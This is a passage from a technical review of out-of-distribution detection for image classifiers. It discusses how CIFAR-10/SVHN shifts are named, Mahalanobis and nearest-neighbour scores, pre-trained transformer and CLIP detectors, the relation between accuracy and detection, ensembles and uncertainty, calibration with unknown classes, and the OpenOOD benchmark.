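In 2026, researchers still disagree about what to call the shift from CIFAR-10 to SVHN. Ray calls it "domain shift" because SVHN's digits look different from CIFAR-10's objects, and reserves "semantic shift" for 50 CIFAR-100 classes with no close relatives in CIFAR-10. In *TASTE*, Kozyra and Reinert (2026) class both SVHN and Places365 as "semantic dataset shift", but add that these images also differ statistically from CIFAR-10's.

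The names "domain shift" and "semantic" each describe half of the change from CIFAR-10 to SVHN. In research on adapting classifiers to new domains, the classes usually stay the same while the style changes, as with DomainNet's sketches. SVHN is not a domain shift in that sense, because none of CIFAR-10's labels fits a digit. "Semantic" correctly describes the change in labels, but it can lead readers to take an AUROC on SVHN as a measure of how well a detector recognises new classes. Ray's semantic test has a different weakness. It leaves out classes such as bears and foxes because they resemble CIFAR-10's dogs and cats, but these may be the new classes that a classifier is most likely to mislabel with confidence.

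*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses "semantic shift" just as loosely for ImageNet. It lists MNIST's handwritten digits and a set of COVID images as semantic shifts, although both also look nothing like ordinary photographs.

*Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) defines semantic and covariate shift by image frequency, so both can be measured without class labels. Semantic shift changes the coarse structure that remains after blurring, while the fine detail still depends on that structure in the same way. Covariate shift changes the fine detail and leaves the coarse structure alone. These definitions can disagree with the ordinary meaning of the terms. For example, slightly brightening a set of dog photographs by adding the same amount to every pixel changes only their coarse structure, so it would count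 as a semantic shift even though the photographs still show dogs.

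## Distance in feature space and large pre-trained models

The density models that assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers than to training images worked on raw pixels, where smoothness strongly affects likelihood. A classifier's features leave out much of the pixel detail, so a density fitted to them might work better. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) tried this on ordinary trained classifiers in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They modelled the features of each class as a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution centred on the class mean, and flagged images whose features were far from every class mean.

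### A distance that allows for spread

The score for an image x is

M(x) = max over classes c of −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c),

where f(x) is the feature vector and μ_c is the average feature vector of the training images in class c. The covariance matrix Σ describes how features spread around their class means, pooled over all classes. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks differences in directions where features normally vary a lot and enlarges them where features hardly vary. M(x) is therefore minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, and a very low value is a sign of an unfamiliar image.

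Suppose a network has only two features and two equally common classes, "dog" with mean (0, 0) and "ship" with mean (10, 0). Within each class, the features are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. The squared Mahalanobis distance to "dog" is then x₁²/4 + x₂²/0.25. Image A has features (2, 0) and image B has features (0, 1.5). B is closer to the dog mean in Euclidean distance, at 1.5 against 2, but its squared Mahalanobis distance is 9 against 1 for A, because the second feature varies less within each class.

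MSP ranks these two images in the wrong order. If each class is a Gaussian with the same covariance, the class probabilities have exactly the form of a softmax, which is why Lee and colleagues expected the Gaussian model to suit a softmax classifier. Here the probability of "dog" is 99.94% for A and 99.9996% for B. This probability depends only on the first feature, so moving B any distance along the second would not change it.

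For a 34-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, Lee and colleagues reported these results.

| Score | AUROC | Digits detected when 95% of CIFAR-10 images pass |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 89.9% | 32.5% |
| ODIN | 96.7% | 86.6% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 93.9% | 54.5% |
| With a pixel change | 98.3% | 92.3% |
| With several layers | 98.4% | 91.5% |
| With both | 99.1% | 96.4% |

The distance alone beat MSP but not ODIN. One addition changes the image's pixels as ODIN does, except that the change moves the image's features towards the nearest class mean. The other computes a distance at several depths of the network and takes a weighted sum.

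### Why the first results did not hold up

Lee and colleagues chose the settings for both additions on a validation set that included SVHN digits. They found the layer weights by training a small classifier to tell CIFAR-10 images from these digits, so the detector that scored 99.1% had already been partly trained on SVHN.

They also tried tuning without digits, using CIFAR images altered to fool the classifier instead. The AUROC on SVHN fell from 99.1% to 95.5% for the CIFAR-10 network and from 98.4% to 84.4% for a CIFAR-100 network. Both lower scores were still about five points above MSP.

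Zhang and colleagues list the paper among those that tuned detectors on test samples. Under their common protocol, the plain distance averaged 84.2% on near-OOD images and 89.7% on far-OOD images for CIFAR-10, slightly below MSP on both. For CIFAR-100, it averaged only 58.7% on near-OOD images, compared with 80.3% for MSP. The version that uses several layers did worse on near-OOD images, averaging 60.4% for CIFAR-10 and 46.3% for CIFAR-100, which is worse than guessing.

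Tuning accounts for much of the drop on CIFAR-10. The plain distance has no settings to tune, and its original 93.9% on SVHN is not far from the later 89.7%, which is an average over four datasets with a smaller network. The layer weights are more sensitive to the choice of unknown images. Lee and colleagues found that early layers often detected scenes and Tiny ImageNet pictures better than the final features did. Early layers respond mostly to low-level appearance, so they probably help little when the unknown images come from the other CIFAR dataset.

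But tuning can't explain why the plain distance did so badly on CIFAR-100. That failure has to come from the features themselves.

### Relative distance and nearest neighbours

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, split the squared distance into a sum,

l₁²/λ₁ + l₂²/λ₂ + …,

with one term for each principal direction of Σ. Here l is the image's offset from the class mean in that direction and λ is the usual variance. In a network trained on CIFAR-100, the 120 directions with the largest variance separated CIFAR-10 images from known ones. The two groups had similar distances in all the others, but those terms still went into the total and swamped the useful part. The AUROC was 75.0%.

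Their relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training images without regard to class:

RMD_c = MD_c − MD₀.

The two distances are nearly equal in directions unrelated to the classes, so subtracting one from the other cancels them there. Jie Ren's earlier likelihood ratio for density models likewise subtracts a background term. Subtracting the distances raised the AUROC to 81.1%. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, it raised the near-OOD average for CIFAR-100 from 58.7% to 80.2%, which only matched MSP.

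The subtraction can also remove a useful signal. In the example with dogs and ships, the second feature doesn't distinguish the classes, so it cancels. The relative distance is about 0.7 for image A and −0.9 for image B, so B again looks more familiar. The subtraction works if unknown images differ from known ones mainly in the directions that separate the known classes.

In 2022, Sun and colleagues applied nearest-neighbour detection to trained classifiers. The method scales every feature vector to length one, finds the stored training images closest to the test image, and flags the test image if they are far away. It does not require a Gaussian. Zhang and colleagues measured 90.6% near-OOD and 93.0% far-OOD for CIFAR-10, better than either Mahalanobis version. The advantage disappeared on ImageNet, where its near-OOD average was 71.1%, against 76.0% for MSP.

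### The length of the feature vector

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, asked why the Mahalanobis distance works well for some ImageNet models and badly for others that classify equally well. If the features of a class followed a Gaussian in a thousand dimensions, their vectors would all have nearly the same length. In some networks, however, the lengths vary widely, both within a class and between classes. Longer vectors then receive larger distances, whether or not the image shows a known class. A plain black picture produces weak activations and therefore a short vector, so it can be mistaken for a known class.

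NINCO is a set of images from outside ImageNet's classes. With a threshold that accepted 95% of known images, the transformer SwinV2 accepted 58.2% of the NINCO images. A less accurate transformer, whose vector lengths behaved roughly as expected under a Gaussian, accepted 31.3%.

The proposed fix is to divide each feature vector by its length before computing the means and the covariance. This consistently improved detection across 44 ImageNet models and also helped on CIFAR. It discards the vector's length, which can itself help identify unfamiliar images, since CIFAR-10 networks tend to produce shorter vectors for them. But for such a network, the unscaled distance probably treats short vectors as familiar, so little is lost by discarding the length.

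In 2026 Ray combined this scaling with features from two depths of a CIFAR-10 network and reported an average AUROC of 94.8%, against 89.7% for nearest neighbours. The comparison is uneven because the last stage of Ray's detector was trained on 5,000 SVHN digits, and one of the three test sets consisted of other SVHN digits. Comparing versions of Ray's detector is more informative. Adding a training loss that pulls each class's features towards their centre improved classification accuracy but lowered the average AUROC to 93.7%, so tighter clusters did not improve detection.

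### Starting from a pre-trained transformer

Most of the CIFAR classifiers described so far started from random weights. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) used a Vision Transformer (ViT), a network that treats an image as a sequence of small patches. They started from weights trained on ImageNet-21K, continued training on CIFAR-100 (fine-tuning), and applied the usual scores with CIFAR-10 as the unknown images.

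| Network fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 | Accuracy | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT, a large convolutional network | 91.6% | 83.7% | 90.1% |
| ViT with a ResNet-50 front end | 91.7% | 92.1% | 96.2% |
| MLP-Mixer, which has no attention layers | 90.4% | 90.2% | 95.3% |
| ViT, fine-tuning stopped early | 88.7% | 88.8% | 93.1% |
| ViT pre-trained without labels (DINO) | 89.0% | 81.3% | 88.8% |

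They gave about 85% as the best earlier result, omitting *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection from Semantic Similarity Scores* (Rafiee, Gholamipoor and Kollmann, 2020), which had reported an AUROC close to 100% on this pair. That method used no class labels and compared each test image with its nearest training images. In the easier direction, with CIFAR-10 as the known data, the ViT with the ResNet front end reached 98.5%.

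Pre-training data accounted for only part of the gain. BiT was also pre-trained on ImageNet-21K and was almost as accurate as the best ViT, but its AUROC was six points lower. Labels in pre-training helped too, since DINO, which is pre-trained without them, did worse than an early-stopped ViT of similar accuracy.

Fine-tuning was also essential. When Ren and colleagues used a ViT's pre-trained features without fine-tuning, the Mahalanobis distance scored 67.2% and the relative distance 79.9%, no better than a network trained on CIFAR-100 from scratch. After fine-tuning, the scores were 94.4% and 93.1%. The relative distance no longer improved on the plain one, perhaps because fine-tuning had made most of the features relevant to the classes.

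An AUROC of 96.2% still leaves many false alarms. When set to detect 95% of the CIFAR-10 images, the best model also wrongly flagged 18.7% of the CIFAR-100 images.

The same model scored 97.8% on SVHN but only 94.0% on Places365, so the scenes were harder for it than CIFAR-10. This may be because 7.5% of the scenes show CIFAR-100 classes. A detector that scored 50% on those scenes and 97.5% on the rest would average 93.9%.

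### A few examples, or only a name

Fort and colleagues next gave the detector a few images from the unknown classes. They trained a simple classifier on the fine-tuned features, using CIFAR-100's hundred classes and CIFAR-10's ten, and scored each test image by the total probability assigned to the hundred known classes. One example per unknown class raised the AUROC from 96.2% to 98.7%, and ten per class raised it to 99.5%. Without fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, one example per class gave only 88.7%.

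These examples came from the same classes as the test images. The experiment therefore fits a team that already has examples of a particular kind of stray image and wants to detect more of them. It gives little evidence about detecting kinds of image that nobody has collected.

In another experiment, Fort and colleagues used CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet. CLIP turns images and text into vectors in the same space, so it can classify an image from class names alone by finding the name closest to the image. Without training anything on CIFAR, they gave CLIP the names of the known and unknown classes, applied softmax to all the similarities, and added up the probabilities of the known names.

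| Known images | Unknown images | Known names only | Names added for the unknown images | AUROC with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 69.5% | CIFAR-10's class names | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.2% | CIFAR-100's class names | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 93.1% | "number" | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 96.9% | "number" | 99.95% |

The added names have to match the unseen classes. When Fort and colleagues instead added phrases such as "the opposite of" followed by each known name, the AUROC for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 was 61.4%, lower than with no added names. With the correct names, the task becomes ordinary classification between two lists of class names.

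### The errors that remained

Fort and colleagues looked at the CIFAR-10 images that the fine-tuned ViT rated as most like CIFAR-100. The top two were labelling mistakes in CIFAR-10, a fox labelled "cat" and a kangaroo labelled "deer". Another was a tractor labelled "truck". Foxes, kangaroos and tractors are all CIFAR-100 classes, so the detector correctly accepted these pictures, but the benchmark counted them as errors.

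The next group of mistakes involved cars and trucks that resembled CIFAR-100's buses and streetcars. CIFAR-10's "automobile" class and CIFAR-100's "bus" class both include many vans. Pickup trucks also caused mistakes, despite Krizhevsky's instruction to keep them out of CIFAR-10. On SVHN, the model's mistakes included digits in a wavy typeface that looked like worms, a CIFAR-100 class. Such images limit the score that any detector can reach without learning the datasets' mistakes.

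The researchers tried the task themselves to estimate how hard it is for people. They picked out the CIFAR-10 images from a mixture of both datasets and scored 95.9% over 3,780 images, below the model's 98.5% in the same direction. The comparison favours the model, because a person's click gives only a yes or no, while the model ranks every image on a continuous scale.

### Whether pre-training gives the answer away

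ImageNet-21K contains labelled photographs of dogs, ships and trucks, and CLIP's captioned images almost certainly do too. These models had therefore learned about CIFAR-10's classes before anyone tested whether they could detect those classes as unseen. Zhang and colleagues require classifiers in their benchmark to train on the known dataset, but make exceptions for CLIP and DINOv2, a successor to DINO. According to this objection, the 96% measures whether a model that has already been trained on images of dogs can detect that "dog" is missing from CIFAR-100's list of classes.

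Defenders can answer that real systems also start from pre-trained models. If a food classifier was pre-trained on millions of faces, that helps it reject a selfie, and a test that excludes such pre-training would underrate the product. Müller and Hein note that the best models for many tasks are pre-trained on large collections, some of which may not be public.

This is a good answer for common objects, but not for a newly discovered species or a vehicle that did not exist when the training images were collected. If the training images are private, outsiders also can't check which classes are new to the model. The 67.2% for the ViT without fine-tuning shows that exposure alone is not enough either.

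Fort and colleagues avoided the leak in an experiment on bacterial DNA. They pre-trained a transformer on unlabelled sequences from the known bacteria and from others discovered between 2011 and 2016, then tested it on classes discovered after 2016. The Mahalanobis AUROC was 77.5%, compared with 64.8% for a smaller network without pre-training. Pre-training can help with classes it never included, although part of this gain may come from the change of network. DNA is too different from photographs for this experiment to show how much of the 96% on CIFAR depends on earlier exposure.

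### Zero-shot detectors in 2026

Detectors built on CLIP and similar models are called zero-shot when they need no training on the known dataset. Researchers usually compare them on ImageNet and recommend the one that scores best. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (July 2026), de la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues tested whether that ranking holds on other datasets. They ran seven detectors with CLIP on 17 known datasets, and every detector accepted more than 80% of the unknown images as known on at least one of those datasets.

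The table shows the FPR95 of four of the detectors on datasets with their own standard sets of unknown images. Known images are the positives, and a lower FPR95 is better.

| Known dataset | MaxLogit | MCM | Mahalanobis | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 72.7% | 60.0% | 96.6% | 46.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 14.5% | 19.4% | 18.1% | 36.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.5% | 82.4% | 37.7% | 88.7% |
| MNIST | 23.5% | 30.8% | 0.2% | 69.0% |

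MaxLogit is the similarity between the image and the closest class name. MCM applies softmax to the similarities and takes the largest probability. NegLabel adds words from WordNet that are unlike the known class names, and flags an image that matches these words better than the class names. Of the four methods, NegLabel was the best on ImageNet-1K and the worst on the other three datasets. The Mahalanobis distance ranked last on ImageNet-1K but first on CIFAR-100 and MNIST.

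de la Jara and colleagues explain the reversals by two kinds of evidence. Level is how well an image matches its best class name, and sharpness is how far that match stands out from the average match. MCM keeps only sharpness, since softmax ignores anything added equally to all the similarities. This suits ImageNet, where a known image usually has one clear winner among a thousand names. MaxLogit keeps the level, which separates some other datasets better.

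NegLabel fails for a different reason. It is meant to choose words that suit the known classes, but for the other datasets tested it chose almost the same words as for ImageNet, with an overlap of about 90%. Those words describe the unknown images in ImageNet tests well but work much less well for CIFAR-100 or MNIST. NegLabel's broad word list gave an average AUROC of 66.7% over the CIFAR-100 test sets, whereas Fort and colleagues had obtained 94.7% with CIFAR-10's actual class names.

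Newer models have reduced the errors on CIFAR. With CLIP, the best detector that used only class names accepted 61.7% of the unknown images for CIFAR-100. With SigLIP 2 and PE-Core, more recent models of the same type, the figures were 32.6% and 39.7%. For CIFAR-10, all three figures were below 15%. With CLIP, a Mahalanobis detector that used unlabelled images from the known dataset had an average AUROC of 95.9% for CIFAR-10 and 90.9% for CIFAR-100. However, CLIP labelled only 66.7% of the CIFAR-100 test images correctly, compared with 91.7% for the fine-tuned ViT from 2021.

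De la Jara and colleagues also propose a guard that ranks an image against known images by its original score, its level and its sharpness, and keeps the lowest of the three ranks, so it rejects an image that is unusual in any one respect. With CLIP, the guard lowered the Mahalanobis detector's FPR95 from 18.1% to 8.2% for CIFAR-10 and from 37.7% to 31.3% for CIFAR-100, although they had developed it on smaller versions of the same tests. With the same settings on PE-Core, it made MCM worse on CIFAR-10.

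## What accuracy and uncertainty say about unknown classes

Most of these detectors take their scores from a network trained only to classify. A more accurate classifier might detect unknown classes better, or it might do worse, because a network that fits its own classes closely could assign more unfamiliar images to them. Some researchers have tested this by comparing accuracy with AUROC across many networks. Others have tried to improve uncertainty estimates, for example by averaging the predictions of several networks.

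### More accurate classifiers on withheld classes

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, trained a small network on some classes and tested whether it could detect images from other classes. With MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, they trained on six classes and withheld four. They also trained on four CIFAR-10 classes and tested on 50 CIFAR-100 classes, and trained on 20 Tiny ImageNet classes and tested on the other 180. Across these datasets and three training methods, the correlation between accuracy on the known classes and AUROC was 0.95.

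Part of this correlation comes from differences between the datasets. MNIST digits are easy to classify and withheld digits are easy to detect, while Tiny ImageNet is hard in both respects. Pooling the two would give a high correlation even if accuracy had no effect on detection within either dataset. A more informative test keeps the dataset fixed and varies only the training, as Vaze and colleagues did on Tiny ImageNet.

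| Training on 20 Tiny ImageNet classes | Accuracy | AUROC, maximum logit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 passes through the data | 64.3% | 69.6% |
| 200 passes, better learning-rate schedule | 77.7% | 74.8% |
| Stronger random changes to the images as well | 79.8% | 76.6% |
| 600 passes, with a gradual start | 82.5% | 78.4% |
| Label smoothing as well | 84.2% | 83.0% |
| Five such networks averaged | 85.3% | 84.0% |

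Across all the variants tested, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.93, but the gain in detection per point of accuracy varied. Training for 200 passes instead of 100 raised accuracy by 13.4 points and AUROC by 5.2. Label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full confidence in the correct class, raised accuracy by only 1.7 points and AUROC by 4.6. It probably improved detection in a way that accuracy does not measure.

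The experiment also changed how researchers saw earlier progress. Papers on open-set recognition had usually compared new methods with an MSP baseline that had an AUROC of 57.7% on Tiny ImageNet and used networks trained for only 30 passes. An ordinary classifier reached 83.0% with the better training and the maximum logit as the score. The leading specialised method reached 82.5% when Vaze and colleagues gave it the same improvements, and the two methods' averages over six tests differed by only 0.03 points.

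Vaze and colleagues justify the link through calibration. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the labels it gives with 80% confidence are correct. With unlimited data, the usual training loss is lowest when the classifier is perfectly calibrated. More accurate classifiers should therefore tend to be better calibrated, and their low confidence should be a better sign of a mistake. However, this calibration is measured only on images from the known classes, so a classifier can be perfectly calibrated on CIFAR-10 and still give every house number 99% confidence.

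### Why known classes get longer feature vectors

Vaze and colleagues' second explanation is based on the length of the feature vector. They trained a network on six CIFAR-10 classes and measured this length throughout training. At first, known and unknown classes had vectors of similar length. As training continued, the vectors for known classes grew much more than those for unknown classes.

The training loss explains the growth. If the final layer adds no constants, doubling the length of the feature vector doubles every logit. With two classes, the loss for an image is

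log(1 + exp(−m)),

where m is the correct class's logit minus the other one. If m is 2, doubling the length lowers the loss from 0.13 to 0.02. If the network has the image wrong and m is −2, doubling raises the loss from 2.13 to 4.02, while halving lowers it to 1.31. Training therefore favours long vectors for easy images and short ones for images that the network might misclassify. Vaze and colleagues suggest that unknown classes get short vectors because the network processes them like difficult training images. A stronger classifier can lengthen the vectors of more known images, which widens the gap.

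This supports using scores that retain the length, such as the maximum logit and the energy score. Wang and colleagues found that known bird species produced longer vectors than unknown ones, as CIFAR-10's classes did, and that these two scores tended to do best across their tests. But the scores' advantage over MSP was small for unknown classes, as these AUROCs for ordinarily trained networks show.

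| Known images | Test images | What changes | MSP | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Classes and appearance | 93.65% | 94.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | Places365 | Classes and appearance | 90.77% | 91.64% |
| Six CIFAR-10 classes | The other four | Classes | 91.78% | 92.54% |
| ImageNet | Similar classes from the larger ImageNet | Classes | 75.01% | 75.05% |
| ImageNet | Paintings, toys and other renditions | Appearance | 80.53% | 86.71% |
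| ImageNet | Damaged photographs | Appearance | 64.63% | 67.92% |

On CIFAR-10, the maximum logit gained less than one point. On ImageNet, it made almost no difference for new classes but gained six points on artistic renditions of known ones. The six-point gain would count against it in any test where the detector should accept a painting of a dog as a dog.

Wang and colleagues also propose outlier-aware accuracy, which counts a decision as correct if the detector accepts an image that the classifier labels correctly or flags one that the classifier would mislabel. Averaged over thresholds, this accuracy was 66.1% for MSP and 65.8% for the maximum logit, so the maximum logit's small advantage disappeared.

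### Where the link with accuracy weakens

Wang and colleagues found that more accurate classifiers were better at detecting unseen classes on small datasets but worse on large ones. This seems to contradict Vaze and colleagues, who found that accuracy and detection were positively correlated for ImageNet classifiers too. The correlation was 0.88 for unseen classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for less similar classes, and at least 0.99 among ResNets alone. However, Vaze and colleagues compared network designs on ImageNet, whereas Wang and colleagues mainly compared training methods. A deeper ResNet may improve both accuracy and detection even if a new training loss improves one at the expense of the other.

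Even on CIFAR-10, a training method can raise accuracy while making a classifier worse at detecting unknown classes. Mixup trains a network on blends of two images, with the label divided between their classes. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it raised a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 95.5% to 95.8%. But the average AUROC over six outside datasets fell from 93.4% to 87.8% with MSP, and from 94.4% to 86.6% with the maximum logit. With the energy score, the AUROC on SVHN fell from 94.6% to 78.9%. Wang and colleagues attribute these drops to the divided labels, which appear to reduce the largest logits.

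In the four tests from open-set recognition, most of which withheld classes from the same or a closely related dataset, mixup raised the maximum logit's average AUROC from 90.3% to 90.7%. Mixup therefore seems to hurt detection of images from outside datasets but not of withheld classes.

More recently, Li and colleagues compared 54 ImageNet classifiers with nine types of architecture and six kinds of pre-training. They used MSP to detect images of textures and images from ImageNet-OOD, which is drawn from classes in the larger ImageNet that do not overlap with the 1,000 known ones. Among weak and middling classifiers, AUROC rose almost linearly with accuracy. On ImageNet-OOD, AUROC was more scattered from about 75% accuracy upwards and depended more on the pre-training data. Some of the best classifiers had been pre-trained on the larger ImageNet, so they had probably been trained on the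 "unknown" classes. Their AUROC was much higher than that of other classifiers with nearly the same accuracy.

Fort and colleagues' pre-trained networks had a similar gap on CIFAR-100. Making a weak classifier more accurate is therefore likely to improve its detection of unseen classes, but accuracy is a poor way to choose between strong classifiers.

### Ensembles on damaged images and house numbers

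A detector needs an estimate of uncertainty for each image, which a classifier's overall accuracy doesn't provide. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared several ways to estimate it. They trained 20-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 and tested them on SVHN digits and on CIFAR-10 images with 16 kinds of damage, each at five strengths.

A deep ensemble averages the probabilities from several networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Dropout averages the results of running a single network repeatedly with random parts switched off. Temperature scaling uses a softmax temperature chosen on held-out CIFAR-10 images.

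Ovadia and colleagues measured expected calibration error on the damaged images. They grouped predictions by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Over all types and strengths of damage, the table shows the median error and the upper quartile, which a quarter of the cases exceeded.

| Method | Median calibration error | Upper quartile |
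|---|---|---|
| Single network | 12.7% | 28.8% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% |
| Dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 3.7% | 11.0% |
| Dropout before the last layer only | 13.6% | 29.2% |

Accuracy and calibration both worsened for every method as the damage increased. Dropout had the lowest median error, but ensembles held up best under severe damage and were the most accurate. Doubling the number of filters in a single network brought no such improvement, so the ensemble's advantage was not due to size alone. Five networks gave most of the benefit, although ensembles of up to 50 were slightly better.

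For the digits, Ovadia and colleagues compared histograms of confidence and entropy. The entropy of a prediction is

H(p) = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_k log p_k),

which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all k classes have equal shares. Ensembles gave high entropy on SVHN, and temperature scaling gave the highest. The methods that estimated uncertainty only in the last layer did worse than a single ordinary network.

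A high temperature raises the entropy on photographs of dogs and ships as well as on house numbers, so high entropy on house numbers is not enough for good detection. An AUROC would show more directly than the SVHN histogram whether the two groups became easier to separate.

Ovadia and colleagues also tested text classifiers on new classes from a familiar source, training them on ten internet newsgroups and testing them on ten others. Only ensembles had consistently higher entropy on messages from the unseen newsgroups. In a test with ten known and sixty unknown classes of bacteria, ensembles again did best, but fewer than 65% of the labels they gave with at least 90% confidence were correct.

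### Separating disagreement from shared uncertainty

An ensemble can have high entropy because each member spreads its probability over several classes, or because confident members choose different ones. For an ensemble whose members give the predictions p⁽¹⁾ to p⁽ᴹ⁾, with average p̄,

H(p̄) = average of H(p⁽ᵐ⁾) + disagreement.

Researchers often call the average member entropy aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the image itself, as when a blurred animal could be a cat or a dog. They call the disagreement epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing which of many possible networks is right. The disagreement term in the formula is the mutual information between the label and the choice of network.

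Take three ensembles, each with two members and two classes, and use natural logarithms.

| Members' predictions | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.1) | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

The ensembles in the top two rows have the same average prediction, (0.5, 0.5), so MSP and total entropy can't distinguish them. A detector that uses disagreement would flag only the image in the top row. This seems desirable if the middle image shows a blurred cat and the top image shows something the networks never learned.

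Every version of the score can miss the case in the bottom row. If all the members confidently label a fox as a dog, both the total entropy and the disagreement are low. Networks with the same design and training data may well make the same mistake, so averaging their predictions does not guarantee a warning.

### Whether more training data removes the disagreement

Li and colleagues object that disagreement measures uncertainty about the network's parameters, not whether an image comes from a known class. As the training set grows, fewer parameter values fit it well. With unlimited data, both the uncertainty and the disagreement would disappear, so a detector based on disagreement would no longer flag images from unknown classes, such as foxes or house numbers.

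They trained a single linear layer to distinguish airplanes, dogs and trucks, using fixed features from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. They used a Laplace approximation, which places a bell-shaped distribution around the best parameter values, and averaged the predictions over it. As they added training images, this distribution narrowed and detection got worse, approaching the result for a single set of parameters.

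The experiment supports the objection for a last layer on fixed features, but a deep ensemble is different because its members also learn their own features, and many different networks can fit the same training data. Training on unlimited photographs of airplanes, dogs and trucks would make the members' predictions agree on such photographs. Their predictions could still differ on a house number, because no training image shows what the output for a digit should be.

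This reply shows only that ensemble members can disagree on unknown images. Training does not ensure that they will, and their shared design could still lead them all to the same wrong answer. Ovadia and colleagues found that ensembles remained better calibrated than single networks on ImageNet, a much larger training set, but they measured this on damaged images of known classes. The Tiny ImageNet test is more relevant because it used classes withheld from training. Averaging five networks raised the AUROC on those classes by one point and accuracy by about as much.

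The objection therefore undermines the claim that a perfect estimate of epistemic uncertainty would solve the problem, since that estimate measures uncertainty about the model's parameters. The objection doesn't show that ensembles are useless as detectors.

### Calibration when half the images have no right label

Temperature scaling and ensembles can make a classifier's confidence match its accuracy on known classes. The two no longer match when images from unknown classes are added, because every label the classifier gives those images is wrong. Suppose it labels 100 CIFAR-10 images with 95% confidence and gets 95 right. If it also labels 25 house numbers with 95% confidence, 95 of the 125 labels are right, or 76%. With one house number instead of 25, 94% would be right. The right confidence therefore depends on how common unknown images are.

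Hendrycks and colleagues measured this effect in 2018 with equal numbers of known and unknown images. They sorted the predictions by confidence into groups of about 100 and calculated the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and accuracy across the groups. For CIFAR-10, this error was 19.4% with temperature scaling alone and 9.3% after training with Outlier Exposure, which penalises confident predictions on an auxiliary set of images. For CIFAR-100, it fell from 14.7% to 8.2%.

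Some of the remaining error comes from softmax. The largest of k probabilities that sum to one can't be below 1/k, so a CIFAR-10 classifier always has at least 10% confidence in its label, but the correct confidence for a house number is zero. Even a classifier that was perfectly calibrated on known images and had exactly 10% confidence on every unknown one would have an error of about 7% on an equal mixture, if the two groups never shared a confidence level.

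Hendrycks and colleagues removed this floor by stretching the confidence p to

(p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k),

which turns 10% into 0 for ten classes and leaves 100% unchanged. For CIFAR-10, stretching reduced the error from 19.4% to 17.8% without Outlier Exposure and from 9.3% to 6.7% with it. It made little difference for CIFAR-100, where the floor is only 1%. Stretching also keeps every image in the same order, so it can't change the AUROC.

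Calibration and detection can differ even more. If a classifier is right on 95% of known images and half of all images are unknown, 47.5% of its labels are correct. A classifier that gave every image a confidence of 47.5% would be perfectly calibrated on this mixture, but its AUROC would be 50%. Ovadia and colleagues warn of the same weakness in expected calibration error. Before Outlier Exposure, the CIFAR-100 classifier had a lower calibration error than the CIFAR-10 classifier (14.7% against 19.4%) but also a lower average AUROC (73.1% against 89.3%).

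## One protocol for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 2022 to 2024

By 2022 researchers had published dozens of detectors, but readers could rarely compare their results directly. Liang and colleagues had tested ODIN mainly on a DenseNet with cropped Tiny ImageNet images, while Lee and colleagues had used a ResNet and tuned their detector on digits from the same source as the test digits. Zhang and colleagues surveyed the test sets in more than a hundred papers from the main machine learning and computer vision conferences and found no consistent choice of unknown images for each training set. Several of the papers still used the resized images with processing artefacts.

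Yang, Wang and colleagues added other complaints in *OpenOOD* (2022). Some papers reported only the datasets on which their method did well. Some tests already had scores above 99%, where a gain of 0.2 points means little. Even papers that used the same datasets could prepare the images differently.

### The first version and its surprises

OpenOOD implemented 35 methods in one codebase, including some from open-set recognition and anomaly detection, and ran them on the same data. For the CIFAR tests, the team trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs (passes through the training images). The near-OOD sets were the other CIFAR dataset and Tiny ImageNet. The far-OOD sets were MNIST, FashionMNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), textures and Places365, but not yet SVHN.

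PixMix, which trains a classifier on blends of images, had the highest near-OOD score for CIFAR-10. Its AUROC was 93.1% on near-OOD images and 95.7% on far-OOD images, compared with 86.9% and 89.6% for MSP. Deep ensembles reached 90.6% and 93.2%. For CIFAR-100, an ensemble raised near-OOD AUROC from 80.1% to 82.7% and accuracy from 77.1% to 80.5%.

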